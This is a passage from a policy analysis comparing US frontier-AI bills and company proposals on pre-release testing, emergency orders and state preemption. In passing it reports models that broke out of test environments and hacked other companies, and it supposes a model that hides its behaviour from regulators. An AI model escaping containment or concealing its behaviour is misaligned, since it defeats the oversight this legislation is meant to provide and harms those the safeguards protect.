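A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further, requiring companies to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release, though they wouldn't need to achieve any particular result. The department has experience of national security research and owns some of the world's most powerful computers, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* predicts that industry and civil liberties groups will question giving an energy agency this role. It also quotes the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho,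 who wants checks before release to be paired with a system for reporting harm afterwards, since testing can't identify every risk. The bill provides for yearly reports to Congress but not a standing system for reporting harm.

OpenAI's blueprint, published in June 2026, would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory for the most capable models. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Khan calls this a "well-funded government red team" with a disclosure rule. It would still require more than existing American law does, and embarrassing findings might change some decisions. But a company convinced that the testers were wrong could still release the model, and Khan considers this the weakest point in the design when the risk is a catastrophe.

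In its June framework, Anthropic accepts that governments need some way to block or deter dangerous releases, and lists several options. An agency could act if a company had skipped the required tests, used an unqualified or biased evaluator, or given the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the company's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. To prevent abuse, Congress could bar the agency from relying on its own opinion of the risk, or make it go to court for every remedy.

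In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had already listed both features as options in June, though each was the less strict option.

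Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court, Stan reported. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

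On 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican in the House outlined a SAFE AI Act with safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and an emergency power. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives their reasons. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, cites models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants companies to "show they've done their homework" before wide use, and wants Utah to remain free to make its own rules.

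### If the tester misses its deadline

Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI had not finished testing it in time. Khan objects that this would make the check weakest when the testers were busiest.

If five companies each released a model every two months and CAISI could test two a month, it would receive 30 models a year and test 24. With automatic release, the other six would go out without a completed test. If every model had to wait for its test, the queue would grow by six a year, and after one year a new model would wait about three months before its test began. Khan suggests a limited extension, which would help with a sudden rush but not with a permanent shortage of testers. For that, CAISI needs either more staff or permission to test only the most capable models. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have given it about $100 million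 a year. Khan thinks this funding would fall short mainly for expert salaries and secure facilities for classified work, rather than for computing power.

American drug law also allowed automatic release when the FDA had only 60 days to object to a new drug. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the manufacturer's evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. A deadline can therefore protect the public reasonably well if the tester can suspend it when a company provides too little information. OpenAI's plan would permit release after delays caused by CAISI's "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", and a law based on it should not permit release because of delays the developer causes.

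The best default also depends on the model. Releasing an untested update to an existing chatbot is a modest risk, since the company can withdraw it. Publishing untested weights is much riskier, so publication should wait if the deadline is missed. For a model on the company's own computers, one short extension followed by release to a limited group seems a fair compromise.

The FRONTIER Act sets no deadline for testing before release. It also gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the rules for licensing auditors, but no deadline for issuing a licence. The very large companies need not hire a licensed auditor until a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client, so this duty could be delayed indefinitely, and it never starts if no auditor qualifies.

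### A court or an agency first

Anthropic's leaked draft would require the government to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first, and courts may review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The June controls on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days. An order of that length could begin and end under the FRONTIER Act without a judge considering whether the evidence justified it.

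Requiring officials to go to court first is a good safeguard against the danger Londoño described, that they might punish a company they dislike. This need not be slow, because a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, for up to 14 days, without hearing the other side. But a judge who knows little about AI will want proof of an imminent catastrophe, and an agency that can't demand a company's records may have none. Proof would be even harder to get if the model had learned to hide its behaviour.

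An agency can act on weaker evidence, as California's motor vehicle department did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways before anyone was hurt. Wrongly stopping a release for 45 days would be expensive for the developer, because that is 10 to 15 percent of a typical model's useful life. But waiting too long could be worse, because the harm may not be limited in the way the developer's loss is.

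A shorter emergency order followed by a court hearing would let the agency act nearly as fast. Anthropic's June framework includes a similar provisional measure, which ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. A one-week order would take up about 2 percent of the model's useful life and give the agency time to assemble its case. The FRONTIER Act could adopt this by letting a court review provisional orders after seven days. The Act's requirement for written reasons and published criteria for lifting an order is worth keeping in any version.

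### A minimum or a ceiling

States can add stricter rules if federal law sets a minimum, but not if it sets a ceiling. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". The FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling on three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The audit provision also covers any state requirement to obtain approval before release, so a state could not pass its own version of SB 1047. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply their general laws, including those on liability.

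Preemption was the most unpopular part of the Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have barred state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The draft would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against preemption, according to King, and groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects, but its preemption has no expiry date.

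The argument for a ceiling is strongest for approvals. A company sells the same model throughout the country, so if each state could hold up a release, the slowest state would delay it for everyone. The argument is much weaker for disclosure, because one detailed report can often satisfy several states, and having to send slightly different forms to California and New York is a minor annoyance.

The timing is a more serious flaw. The FRONTIER Act would displace state law as soon as it passed, but large developers would have another year to publish a framework, and the licensed audits might not begin for 18 months or longer. Parshall adds that if a court struck down the federal reporting duties, the bill would not restore the states' powers. A sentence delaying preemption until the federal duties are working, and ending it if they stop, would solve both problems.

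It is unclear which laws the bill displaces. It forbids states to adopt or enforce rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. King takes this to mean new state laws, but the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the bill targets. Companies and states would probably litigate the meaning of "new" for years.

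Anthropic's framework would allow federal preemption of state laws only if Congress first passed strong federal rules, and only for the functions those rules covered. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for the same limits in almost the same words in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Neither would give companies any immunity in exchange for following federal rules. OpenAI wants federal rules to replace state laws on the same frontier risks, leaving matters such as youth protection to the states, but it too opposes a blanket exemption from liability.

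### The new Congress

Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. This is a small obstacle for a bill with sponsors from both parties, and it gives them a chance to correct the text. The lapse would affect the SAFE AI Act's sponsors less, because they were still collecting comments on their outline in November.

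A change of control matters more because the majority party chooses the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing. Republicans hold both chambers until January. In any chamber where they lose the majority, Democrats will be able to start from Jacobs's outline instead of Obernolte's bill, or to call company executives as witnesses. Democrats may insist on a federal minimum, though some Republicans, including Maloy, want one too.

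President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes. That probably favours emergency powers and outside audits over compulsory approval. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in the meantime, so a later federal limit on what states can require would displace duties that companies had already begun to carry out.
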